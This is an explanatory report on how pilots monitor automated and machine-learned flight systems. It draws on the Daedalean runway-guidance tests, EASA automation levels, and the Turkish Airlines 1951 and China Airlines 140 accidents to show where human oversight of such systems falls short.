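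A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the system looks up the runway's width in a database. If *W* is the true width, *w* the width in the image and *f* a constant of the camera, the distance is roughly

*D* = *f* × *W* / *w*

If the database gives a width that is 5% too small, the calculated distance and height are also 5% too small, because the software scales the whole scene by the same factor. The approach angle hardly changes, because it depends on the ratio of height to distance. This happened on a smaller scale during the tests, when the system slightly underestimated both distance and height while its approach angle stayed accurate.

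The system's operational domain is limited to daylight with at least 4 km visibility and the sun more than 5° above the horizon, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. At 70 knots, for example, an aircraft covers that stretch in just under 90 seconds. At the end of it, the aircraft is about 15 seconds from the runway and, on a normal 3° path, about 100 ft up.

### The flight tests in Florida

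Daedalean and the FAA flew the tests on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182. The summary gives eighteen approaches on two flights, but the appendix plots twenty. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft, and the system only displayed guidance. The FAA published the results in May 2022, according to a press announcement on AVweb (2022).

On the first approach, to a runway that was in the training data, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the satellite-navigation track most of the way. The report measures this angle from a point 1 km beyond the start of the runway, so 0.3° is about 25 m of height at 2 nautical miles and 8 m at 0.3 nautical miles. The satellite positions had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, so the comparison could not reveal smaller errors close to the runway.

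The system had mixed results on runways outside its training data. At Vero Beach it worked well on two of four approaches to one runway. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the correct one, but its uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance. It also worked well at the airport's larger runway on the second flight, with the sun shining into the camera. During sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

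These were useful tests of the equipment, but they provide much weaker evidence about monitoring, because the FAA observers were told to look for jitter, lost runways and wrong outlines, and a pilot on a routine landing would not be.

### Connecting the display to an autopilot

As tested, the system is Level 1A. It gives the pilot information and does not recommend an action. If the same output goes to an autopilot, EASA expects the classification to rise, probably to Level 2 or higher, and EASA would then consider more severe failures.

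Aviation engineers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues made a preliminary assessment of the display and of a fully autonomous version without a pilot:

| Failure | Display for a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance disappears without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
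| The system's self-monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |

The network's error is the same in both columns. Wrong guidance on the display is rated only major because, in daylight and clear weather, the pilot is assumed to look out of the window, see the error and correct the path. EASA's version of the example allows for effects up to hazardous even with the display alone.

In a Level 2A version, which falls between the two columns, the autopilot would follow the guidance while a pilot watched. Its assurance level would depend on how reliably the pilot catches errors. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function development assurance level C for the display and level A for autonomous landing. EASA's initial bar on supervised learning, the method Daedalean uses, applies at level A but not at level C, so the same network's eligibility for approval could depend on how far the authority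 relies on the pilot. The evidence for the pilot's reaction time then needs to be as good as the evidence for the network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from a more recent FAA-sponsored project, studies a hypothetical aircraft that straightens itself on the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed neural networks, which estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline. The flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. The researchers assume level A, the most demanding assurance level, and develop a structured argument that the system does what its users need, does it correctly and has no harmful side effects.

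One scenario is at Level 2, where a person can override the autopilot, and another is at Level 3B, where nobody can. The difference may be small in practice, because the person has so little time to intervene. An airliner rolling at 120 knots and pointing 3° away from the centreline drifts sideways by about 3 m every second. From the middle of a runway 45 m wide, it would reach the edge in about seven seconds, and its outer wheels would get there sooner. An override is worth having in that situation, but it would be unwise to base the safety case on it.

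### Airbus's trials and an application for approval

Airbus has applied the same idea to larger aircraft. Its Autonomous Taxi, Take-off and Landing (ATTOL) project fitted a test airliner with sensors, actuators and computers to explore flight guided by computer vision. Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot depend on navigation equipment at every airport.

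Daedalean and Avidyne sought approval first for a less critical product, PilotEye, which uses a neural network to spot other aircraft and shows them on a cockpit display. Avidyne applied for certification in December 2021. Approval was still pending when Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* described PilotEye as a candidate to be the first certified cockpit application with a machine-learned component. PilotEye's intended assurance level was C, the same as for the landing display's guidance. AIN (2024) reported that EASA planned to issue its first approvals of machine-learning components between 2024 and 2028.

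### From spoken words to targets

Boeing's taxiing system also has to turn speech into a route. In flight, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) could similarly turn a controller's instruction into an autopilot target. EASA's examples show two ways to arrange the pilot's check.

A cautious example is a Level 1B assistant that recognises a radio frequency in a controller's message and suggests it to the pilot. The pilot checks the suggestion, then either tunes the radio by hand or accepts the frequency so that the system can load it. EASA classes both methods as Level 1B but says they need different levels of assessment, and it warns of complacency and over-reliance. A similar assistant for headings would need even closer assessment, because a wrong heading, unlike a wrong frequency, takes the aircraft off its path.

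Proxima, the imaginary co-pilot that EASA uses to illustrate Level 2B, is among the most ambitious examples. It could also enter routes in the flight management system and talk to controllers. In its main scenario, the autopilot fails on an approach to Frankfurt and the single pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima takes on other tasks when the pilot has the least attention for checking them.

The frequency assistant is the better model for a system that sets autopilot targets. The display could show the transcript of the controller's instruction beside the proposed target, for example "descend to 6,000 ft" next to 6,000, so that the pilot could compare the two before accepting. The pilot could then notice if the system had extracted the wrong number from a correct transcript, but would notice a misheard instruction only if they had also listened to the radio.

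### What a monitoring pilot can check

A conventional autopilot has a limited list of modes, and a pilot can learn the rule for each one, but a learned model has no such list. Airbus Acubed explains that hand-written rules for recognising a runway fail too easily in varied surroundings, whereas a neural network learns its own features from examples. Daedalean's second network consists of four models with more than two million adjustable values each. A pilot can memorise the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, but not how it reaches an answer.

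Daedalean's best response to this is to draw the runway's outline over the camera picture. If the outline fits and the database is correct, the calculated position must also be right, so the pilot can check the network's result without understanding the network. This check would not have caught the wrong runway width in Florida, because the calculated distance and height would have been wrong even if the outline fit perfectly.

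Learned models can also be wrong with high confidence. Daedalean's four models each estimate the six numbers and state how uncertain they are. For any one of those numbers, the combined uncertainty, expressed as a variance, is

total variance = average of the four stated variances + variance of the four estimates

The second term grows when the models disagree, as they may on an unfamiliar image. But the four models have the same structure and training data, so they could all make the same error on a runway image, and the term would then stay small. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that developers must show that such models do not fail together. In their data, the combined estimate was generally too cautious, which is the safer direction. But the errors departed from the expected pattern mostly at the extremes, where a dangerous landing error would fall.

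Performance guarantees have a similar weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a million test images would be enough to estimate the average error very closely. Collecting them would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and twenty people would need about six weeks to label them. However, a small average error over many landings does not guarantee a small error on any single landing. The team also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were consistently in one direction, probably for lack of training data, and would have shifted the approach path vertically. Smoothing successive pictures removes random errors but not a steady offset like that, and the pilot would see no flicker or jump to reveal it.

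The pilot may not realise that the system has left its operational domain, because a camera and a human eye respond differently to the same light. On the evening flight, the camera's pictures were darker than what the people on board saw. FAA pilots could see a runway that the system failed to detect. The failure was harmless in a display, but it shows that a pilot cannot judge by eye alone whether conditions suit the camera.

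A domain monitor is meant to solve this by comparing each image with the training data and rejecting those that look too different. Daedalean had not finished its monitor and switched it off for the flight tests. In later analysis of recorded images, its precision was 98.6% and its recall was 96.4%. Together, these measures reflect how often it accepted bad images and rejected good ones. The good images it rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. Most of the bad images were false detections collected on earlier flights, so the results do not show how the monitor would handle an entirely new kind of problem.

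An independent conventional check avoids the faults that learned components share. Balduzzi and colleagues consider one necessary to reduce the risk of undetected wrong guidance in autonomous landing, and EASA suggests comparing the system's output with satellite navigation or an instrument landing system where available. But Daedalean's system is partly meant as a backup for when satellite navigation fails or someone interferes with the signal. At a small airfield with no instrument landing system, the pilot would then need the camera most and have neither source to check it against.

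When the monitor rejects an image or uncertainty is high, EASA's version of the landing system switches off its guidance. A pilot flying by hand continues by looking outside. An autopilot that has been following the guidance needs a new instruction, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect it to fall back to holding its attitude or altitude. The pilot then has to recognise the change and take over, possibly at 100 ft with the runway 15 seconds away.

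## Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and the limits of monitoring

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 lost speed on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The aircraft's automation contained no machine learning, but the pilots could monitor and overrule it at any moment, as Level 2A requires. They noticed the problem only a few seconds before it was too late to recover.

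### A landing mode at 2,000 ft

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain, in the left seat, was instructing the first officer, who was flying from the right. The first officer had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force, but this was only his 17th training flight with passengers. A third pilot, the safety pilot, sat behind them to watch for anything they missed.

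The Boeing 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. On this flight the left one read −8 ft while the aircraft was still far above the ground, and the unit marked that value as usable. The autothrottle takes its height from the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left signals a fault. The right-hand autopilot was in use and had the correct height from the right altimeter, so it was still flying the approach while the autothrottle was preparing for touchdown.

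Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and closes the thrust levers. The mode engages only when four conditions hold at once: the radio height is below 27 ft, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor levelling off at one. While the aircraft flew level at 2,000 ft, the last condition was not met. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up only 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, too close to meet the glide path from below, so the crew had to descend onto it from above. When they selected a descent of 1,400 ft per minute, all four conditions were met. The thrust levers moved to idle, and the mode label on both pilots' displays changed to RETARD.

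| Local time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 175 kt, falling | Crew selects the descent; RETARD appears |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 kt | Autopilot begins to follow the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 kt | Crew sets the flaps for landing |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 kt | Speed drops below the selected value |
| 10:25:37 | 500 ft | about 125 kt | Captain calls out "five hundred" |
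| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 kt | Stall warning |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | – | Thrust levers reach full power |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | – | Flight data recording ends |

With the engines idling, the autopilot could stay on the glide path only by raising the nose. This maintained lift as the aircraft slowed but also increased drag, so the speed fell faster and faster. The aircraft took about 15 seconds to slow from 144 to 126 knots and only nine more to reach 107.

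### How long the error was visible

The Dutch Safety Board counts about 100 seconds from the start of the descent to the stall warning, and says the displays showed RETARD for all but the first two seconds. Going by the clock times in its account, the label appeared between 84 and 98 seconds before the warning. Either way, the crew had roughly a minute and a half to read it.

The other signs came later. The crew set the landing flaps 37 seconds before the warning. The thrust should then have increased to balance the extra drag, but the levers stayed at idle. The speed was below the selected value for the last 24 seconds before the warning. For the last 15 seconds the nose was higher than usual on an approach, and for the last nine the box around the speed figure flashed amber.

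Simulator tests after the accident showed that a crew using the normal technique could still recover up to about five seconds after the stall warning began. The crew of flight 1951 therefore had at least 89 seconds between the wrong command and the last moment when the normal technique would have worked, and for at least 84 of those seconds they did not notice the problem. Deciding and acting take only a few seconds. Even a pilot who ignored the mode label and reacted only when the speed dropped below 144 knots would have had 29 seconds, and one who waited for the amber box would have had 14.

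### Why three pilots missed it

Pilots suffer mode confusion when they believe that the automation is following one rule while it is following another. 737 pilots normally see the word RETARD just before the wheels touch. Here it appeared at 2,000 ft, when the aircraft was above the glide path and too fast, so idle thrust, a descent and a falling speed were exactly what the crew wanted. The Dutch Safety Board points out that the aircraft behaved normally for the first 75 seconds. After that, the pilots had to notice that the levers had not moved forward, and people are poor at noticing when something fails to change.

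The label itself is easy to overlook. The Board cites several studies of where pilots look, including Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) and Björklund, Alfredsson and Dekker (2006), as evidence that pilots do not actively look at mode annunciations. It also criticises modern displays for showing speed as a figure on a moving vertical scale. Pilots could recognise a wrong speed on older round dials from the angle of the needle, whereas they have to read a figure and compare it with another. When the captain called out 500 ft, he probably read it from the right side of his main display. At the same eye level, the left side showed a speed of about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value.

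There had been hints of a fault for more than ten minutes. The landing-gear warning horn sounded five times, first at more than 8,000 ft. An attempt to engage the second autopilot disconnected the first one instead. When the crew armed the speed brakes, the panels that rise from the wings after landing, two lights with contradictory meanings came on. The safety pilot remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it. But no manual or training course mentioned that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The documentation suggested instead that the autothrottle used the right altimeter when the right autopilot was engaged. The Board concludes that the crew could not have been expected to work out the risk.

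That conclusion applies to the cause of the problem but not to the falling speed, which any of the three pilots could have read without knowing anything about altimeters. Workload is the more likely reason they missed it. Descending onto the glide path from above required extra selections, which delayed the landing checklist. The captain began it at 10:25:17, six seconds before the speed dropped below the selected value. Several items required the first officer's confirmation, so the checklist occupied him too. The captain then asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew, and the safety pilot was making the announcement three seconds before the stall warning.

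The airline required crews to go around in poor visibility if they had not finished configuring the aircraft and completing the checklist by 1,000 ft. The captain called 1,000 ft at 10:25:04, 43 seconds before the stall warning, with the flaps not yet set for landing, the engines at idle and the checklist not started. He continued, and neither of the others objected. Pressing the go-around button would have ended the retard mode, even if nobody had understood why the thrust was low. Research from the 1990s cited by the Board found that crews often land from approaches that fail such criteria, because they keep judging for themselves whether the landing still looks possible.

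### Losing the thrust a second time

The stick shaker, a stall warning, vibrates the control columns shortly before the wings lose most of their lift. Within a second of it starting, one of the pilots, almost certainly the first officer, pushed the thrust levers a little over halfway forward and pushed the control column forward, a very quick reaction for a startled pilot.

The captain then called "I have" and took over the controls, and the first officer probably let go of the thrust levers. The autothrottle was still engaged and in its landing mode, so it pulled the levers back to idle in about a second. In the mode the pilots thought it was in, the levers would have stayed where the first officer had put them. One of the pilots disengaged the autothrottle at 10:25:50, but by then the levers were at idle, and nobody moved them for another six seconds. The engines needed almost four more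 seconds to reach full power, which left two or three seconds at full power before impact.

Boeing's recovery procedure called for maximum thrust but did not include disconnecting the autothrottle first. The pilots could override the autothrottle by holding the thrust levers forward, but it resumed control as soon as they let go, so a handover between the two pilots was enough to cancel the correction. An AI system that sends commands to an autothrottle could create the same problem unless a firm push on the levers disengages the autothrottle and keeps it off after the pilot lets go.

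By the time full power was available, the aircraft had stalled with 400 to 450 ft of height left. Boeing's simulations put the minimum height loss in recovering from such a stall at about 400 ft, plus 50 ft for each second of delay in applying thrust. The delay was about five seconds, so the aircraft needed

400 ft + 5 × 50 ft = 650 ft.

A more skilful response could still have saved the aircraft. In further tests, pilots who disconnected the autopilot at the first vibration and held the nose just low enough to avoid the stall could wait nine seconds for thrust and lose only about 450 ft. The captain had last practised recovery from a stall warning about 13 years earlier, when he qualified on the 737, while the first officer had practised it within the previous few months. The Board suggests that this explains why they reacted differently.

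### Experiments on monitoring

One crew's failure does not show that people in general are bad at monitoring automation. In the classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied how reliable the automation was and measured how well people detected its failures. People monitored very efficiently when that was their only task, however reliable the automation was. The researchers presented their results as the first experimental evidence that automation-induced complacency harms performance, but that harm arose when people had other tasks as well.

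This closely fits flight 1951, where nobody in the cockpit had monitoring as their only task during the last half minute. The safety pilot came nearest. He noticed the altimeter fault while he was free to observe, but missed the loss of speed while he was dealing with the cabin. The experiment gives less support to the idea that people are incapable of monitoring, though a laboratory session is a poor substitute for years of flights on which the automation works.

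*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of later research, supports the finding. Complacency appears in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias can lead people to miss problems that the automation has not flagged, as well as to follow wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. The review traces both problems to attention, which suggests that telling pilots to be less trusting will achieve little if they are still busy with something else.

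The Dutch Safety Board cites the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight crew reliance on automation* (2004) for the finding that people have more trouble perceiving a malfunction in a system that generally works. This could greatly reduce the safety gained by making an AI system more reliable. As an invented example, suppose the system gives one wrong command in 1,000 and the pilot misses a tenth of them, so that one command in 10,000 is wrong and goes uncorrected. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, but the pilot now misses half of the remaining errors, the figure only falls to one in 20,000. A safety case that used the pilot's old detection rate would put it at one in 100,000, overstating the improvement by a factor of five.

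### Do two pilots catch most errors?

The Board describes six other flights on which a wrong radio height triggered the retard mode during an approach. All six landed safely, including two by the same aircraft in the two days before the accident. These flights give some support to defenders of the pilot's role, who can argue that the accident was a rare exception and that crews usually catch such faults.

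| Approach, 2009 | What else the crew could notice | Time until the crew intervened |
|---|---|---|
| London Heathrow, 23 February | Both autopilots disconnected | 4 s |
| Damascus, 24 February | Little; the autopilot stayed on | 94 s until disengagement |
| Amsterdam, 25 February (flight 1951) | Little; the autopilot stayed on | Only after the stall warning |
| Sydney, 7 April | Both autopilots disconnected; false "10 feet" callout | Under 10 s |
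| Amsterdam, 10 April | Radio height jumped from 1,800 ft to −5 ft | 8 s |
| Calgary, 12 July | Pilot flying by hand felt the levers move | Under 10 s |
| Salzburg, 28 September | Both autopilots disconnected | Under 10 s |

The most instructive case is the Damascus flight, whose crew took about as long to react as the crew of flight 1951. Their speed was already 16 knots below the selected value when the thrust levers went forward, but they were at about 1,400 ft. The crew near Amsterdam reached that stage with less than half the height. On this evidence, the outcome depended on the available height as well as on how well the crew monitored.

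The quick responses mostly came when something conspicuous happened at the same time, such as both autopilots disconnecting. The last four crews also had the advantage of a warning, which Boeing had sent to all 737 operators on 4 March. Seven flights are too few to separate the effect of a conspicuous sign from that of the warning. They also can't give a success rate for crews in general, because the Board learned of them only through somebody's report or a surviving recorder.

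The number of such events is uncertain because crews seldom reported them. Data from the accident aircraft showed wrong radio heights on 148 of its last 1,143 flights, about one in eight, but pilots had reported only a small fraction of these. Neither the Heathrow crew nor the Damascus crew wrote the fault in the aircraft's log. Crews who deal with a fault but don't log it may leave the next crew without a warning.

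Boeing had relied on pilots to catch the error. In 2004 its safety review board considered two approaches on which the retard mode had engaged at 2,100 ft and 1,200 ft. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough indications to intervene in time. The same reasoning could let an AI system qualify for a less demanding assurance level. Most of the crews in the table did intervene in time, but nobody had shown that a busy crew at low height would do so.

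A second pilot also adds less protection than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose that in ordinary moments each pilot misses one error in 20, but that during a tenth of the flight a shared task keeps both busy and each misses 60%. On average each pilot then misses 10.5% of errors. If their lapses were independent, both would miss the same error only about once in 91 times:

0.105 × 0.105 ≈ 0.011.

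Because the lapses coincide, the real figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.038,

or about once in 26. The numbers are invented, but the checklist on flight 1951 was a shared task of this kind, and adding a third pilot did not help because the captain gave him part of it. Two pilots are still much better than one in this example. They are least useful when both are busy, which is often close to the ground, where errors leave the least time.

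### What might make monitoring work

Many airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, which gives them a more active role. The Dutch Safety Board considers it proven that this makes pilots more aware of what the automation is doing. Turkish Airlines' own manual required these calls, but some of its pilots only checked the mode label silently, and the cockpit recorder on flight 1951 picked up none. Even a disciplined crew might have struggled to make every call, because pilots may have to say something else at the same time. The captain omitted two other required calls, about the glide path, while he was talking to air traffic control. A call also helps only if the other pilot realises that RETARD is the wrong mode at 2,000 ft.

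Reserving one pilot for monitoring has better experimental support, since Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient when monitoring was the only task. The role is hard to protect, because a pilot who appears to be doing nothing is the obvious person to call the cabin or finish a checklist, as the safety pilot's last half minute illustrates. An operator of an AI system could forbid such tasks while the system is sending commands near the ground, but a crew of two would then have only one pilot for everything else.

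Alerts can interrupt a pilot who is not looking. The crew did not react to the flashing amber box in nine seconds, but the first officer reacted to the stick shaker within a second. The Board therefore recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning. If a sound had accompanied the amber box and the first officer had reacted as fast as he did to the stick shaker, the crew would have started to add thrust eight or nine seconds earlier, before the aircraft came close to stalling.

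The threshold for a low-speed alert is hard to choose. Speed often dips slightly below the selected value, and pilots would soon start to ignore an alarm that sounded each time. If a dangerous loss of speed happens once in 10,000 approaches and the alarm also sounds needlessly once in 1,000, pilots will hear ten false alarms for every real one. The crew of flight 1951 had already heard the landing gear horn five times for no valid reason, and they did not investigate it. An alert on an AI system's commands would involve the same trade-off, and its threshold would be harder to set because a wrong heading has no equivalent of a stall speed to serve as a limit.

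An explanation might have helped the pilots more than another alarm. If the display had read "RETARD: height −8 ft", either pilot could have seen at once that the reason was absurd. With only the label "RETARD", they had to remember when the mode was appropriate. This supports EASA's demand that an AI system give the reason for a decision in a form the pilot can check. But this is conjecture, because nobody tested such a display in this case. An explanation in small letters at the top of a screen would also be as easy to overlook as the label was.

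Designers can also have the equipment compare the readings instead of the pilot. Some versions of the 737's software compared the left and right radio heights. In the Board's tests the comparison worked as designed, but it did not always prevent the retard mode from engaging, and it could not end the mode once it had begun. Even so, an automatic cross-check has an advantage over a pilot, who can tire or get distracted.

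Cameras that track a pilot's gaze, like those some carmakers use to watch drivers, could detect when nobody had looked at the instruments for a while. Pilots have to look at a silent display to monitor it, but they can look without noticing what it shows. Gaze tracking would have been less help when the captain called 500 ft, because it would probably have recorded him looking at the correct display, a few centimetres from the speed that he didn't take in.

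Some evidence suggests that crews respond better to a fault when they know what it looks like. After the accident, Boeing told crews to monitor their instruments carefully and described the signs of this fault. The four crews who met it afterwards all responded within ten seconds. Given the findings of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* about instructions, the description probably helped more than the advice to be careful. Describing faults in advance will be harder with a learned model, because its makers may not know its characteristic errors until pilots have met some of them in service. It would then depend on crews reporting the errors they catch, which the pilots of this aircraft rarely did.

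## China Airlines flight 140 and the engaged autopilot

Nobody on flight 1951 reacted to the mode label, but the captain of China Airlines flight 140 read the active mode aloud twice. The first officer switched the autopilots off almost a minute before impact. By then the crew had already tried to overpower them, and the aircraft was badly out of balance. It crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A300-600R with conventional automation and no machine learning.

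### From the go lever to the stall

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The first officer, who had about 1,600 flying hours, was flying the approach by hand at night in good visibility. At 1,070 ft he mistakenly triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around. The go lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a hand closing around the knob or pulling the thrust back. The Commission considers that this design contributed to the error.

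The engines gained thrust and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to disengage something, most likely the go-around mode, and to push the nose down. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not determine which one, although the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later account of the accident, names the first officer. The crew probably wanted help getting back to the glide path. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too and commanded a climb.

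| Local time | Height | Tailplane, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | 0.3° | First officer triggers the go lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | 3.5° | Both autopilots engage |
| 20:14:37 | 880 ft | 12.3° | 8.5° | Tailplane stops close to its limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° | First officer disengages both autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° | Stall protection starts to add full thrust |
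| 20:15:03 | about 500 ft | 12.3° | 14.1° | Captain takes over |
| 20:15:11 | 600 ft | 12.3° | 14.1° | Captain decides to go around |
| 20:15:25 | climbing | 8.1° | 11.7° | Stall warning, with the nose 52° up |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 ft | 7.4° | 11.3° | Aircraft reaches its highest point and dives |
| 20:15:45 | Ground | – | – | Impact |

The heights come from air pressure. At its lowest point before the final climb, the aircraft was only about 360 ft above the ground.

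### Two controllers on two surfaces

The A300 has two ways to control pitch. The elevators, hinged to the back of the tailplane, respond directly to the control column. The whole tailplane can also tilt, which pilots call trimming. Trimming normally takes over a steady load from the elevators, so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg on the column disconnected the autopilot, but no amount of force would do so in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing. The first officer's push freed the elevators from the autopilot's actuator, so they moved with the column, while the tailplane remained under automatic control. Because the aircraft was not climbing as go-around mode required, the autopilot kept trimming the tailplane nose-up, by 7° in 19 seconds.

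At first the two inputs roughly cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, as the crew wanted, so the first officer's push appeared to be working. But holding the aircraft down made the autopilot keep trimming against him. The tailplane with its elevators has about three times the area of the elevators alone, and each degree of its movement has a much greater effect. By 20:14:31 the nose was rising again even though he was still pushing.

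He tried other remedies. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of the control column's trim switch three times, but the switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged. The crew also seem to have pressed the button for landing mode, which cannot cancel a go-around on this aircraft. They would have had to select two other modes to leave go-around mode, one for direction and one for height or vertical speed. The simplest remedy was the disconnect button, which the first officer did not press until 31 seconds after the autopilots engaged.

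The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have believed that a pilot could safely overpower them. That belief could have come from his experience on the Boeing 747, or from the fact that the A300 lets a pilot assist the autopilot by hand while it captures the glide path. The flight manual was confusing about the override. It described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but warned pilots not to use it on one that was working normally, without explaining how to tell the difference. The Commission also faults the first officer for not telling the captain how hard he was having to push, since the captain could not feel the force himself.

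Nothing in the cockpit actively alerted the pilots to the moving tailplane. Two trim wheels beside their seats turned with it, but the wheels were out of their normal view and the cockpit was dark. Airbus originally designed a sound to accompany trimming in both manual and automatic flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority asked Airbus to reduce it during automatic landings, when it sounded excessively. Airbus responded by silencing it whenever an autopilot was in command, which removed the one alert that might have warned the crew what their pushing was doing.

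#### What the disconnect button left behind

Disengaging the autopilots stopped the trimming but left the tailplane at 12.3°. The first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Eight seconds after the disengagement, an automatic stall protection called alpha floor detected that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle and commanded full thrust. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust pitches the nose up. The pilots could have counteracted this with correct trim, but with the tailplane at 12.3° the elevators were not powerful enough.

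The captain took over at 20:15:03, pushed the column fully forward and pulled the thrust back. When the nose kept rising, he gave up on landing and restored the thrust for a go-around, which made the climb steeper. The trim switch now worked, but he used it only in short bursts, which suggests he did not know what angle the tailplane was at. The tailplane moved back just 1.4° over about eight seconds.

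If the switch could move the tailplane as fast as the autopilot had, holding it from the moment of disengagement would have restored the original setting in about 19 seconds, at 20:15:08. Even a few degrees of correction would have helped sooner. This rough estimate suggests that a crew who understood the problem could have recovered. A system that a pilot can disengage instantly can still leave the aircraft in a state that takes many seconds to correct. On other aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, equipment outside the autopilot can also move the tailplane after the pilot has switched the autopilot off.

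### The modification that waited for a repair

Crews had fought the same automation before and survived. The FAA describes three incidents.

- In March 1985, an A300 crew pushed the nose down to continue a descent while the autopilot was holding an altitude. The tailplane moved to its nose-up limit, and the nose later rose to 24° before the crew recovered.
- In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki in an A300 triggered the go levers by mistake at about 860 ft and pushed against the autopilot. After he disengaged it and added thrust, the nose rose above 35° and the speed fell to 94 knots. He recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.
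- In February 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 near Moscow pushed against the autopilot during a go-around that they had intended to fly. The nose reached about 88°, and the aircraft went through repeated stalls and steep climbs before the crew regained control.

The Helsinki incident began in almost the same way as the Nagoya accident, but the captain recovered because he used the trim wheel. The crew near Moscow recovered partly because they unintentionally operated the trim switch. These events gave little reason to conclude that crews could reliably recognise the condition. The FAA said the design assumed that pilots would not make prolonged inputs against an engaged autopilot, but pilots had done so in 1985.

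After the 1985 incident, Airbus introduced the automatic disconnection at 15 kg, except during go-around and at the end of an automatic landing. It did not offer a modification extending the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 ft until June 1993. Flight 140's autopilots engaged well above that height, and the Commission concludes that the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim. The modification would not have helped a crew pushing against a go-around that began very close to the ground.

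Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", not "Mandatory", so China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. This seemed reasonable because the airline had sent four of the computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. But none failed between the bulletin's publication and the accident, so the airline modified none of them.

The airline was only partly responsible for the delay. It had to send the computers to a workshop in Singapore, which started this work only in December 1993, less than five months before the accident. After Taiwan's authorities ordered the change on 3 May 1994, China Airlines took about four months to complete it. A prompt decision in 1993 might have protected this aircraft, but only if its computers had been modified in time. The Commission also criticises Airbus for explaining the earlier incidents poorly and the French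 authorities for not making the change compulsory sooner. In August 1994 France gave operators 24 months to make the change, whereas the FAA later gave them 60 days.

The pilots' training had not prepared them for this either. In 1992 the first officer's simulator checklist included a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around. The instructor marked it as completed, but the Commission could not establish what the first officer had practised. The captain's checklist had no such item. He trained on a simulator in Thailand that, according to French and Taiwanese officials, did not reproduce this form of override. A pilot could have pushed against its autopilot without learning how the real aircraft would respond.

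### Paragraph 25.1329

The US certification rule for autopilots in large aeroplanes is paragraph 25.1329. The older version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" so that it could not interfere with their control. Flight 140 had a working button for this, but the rule was of little use to pilots who did not know the autopilot was on, or who thought they could overpower it without pressing the button.

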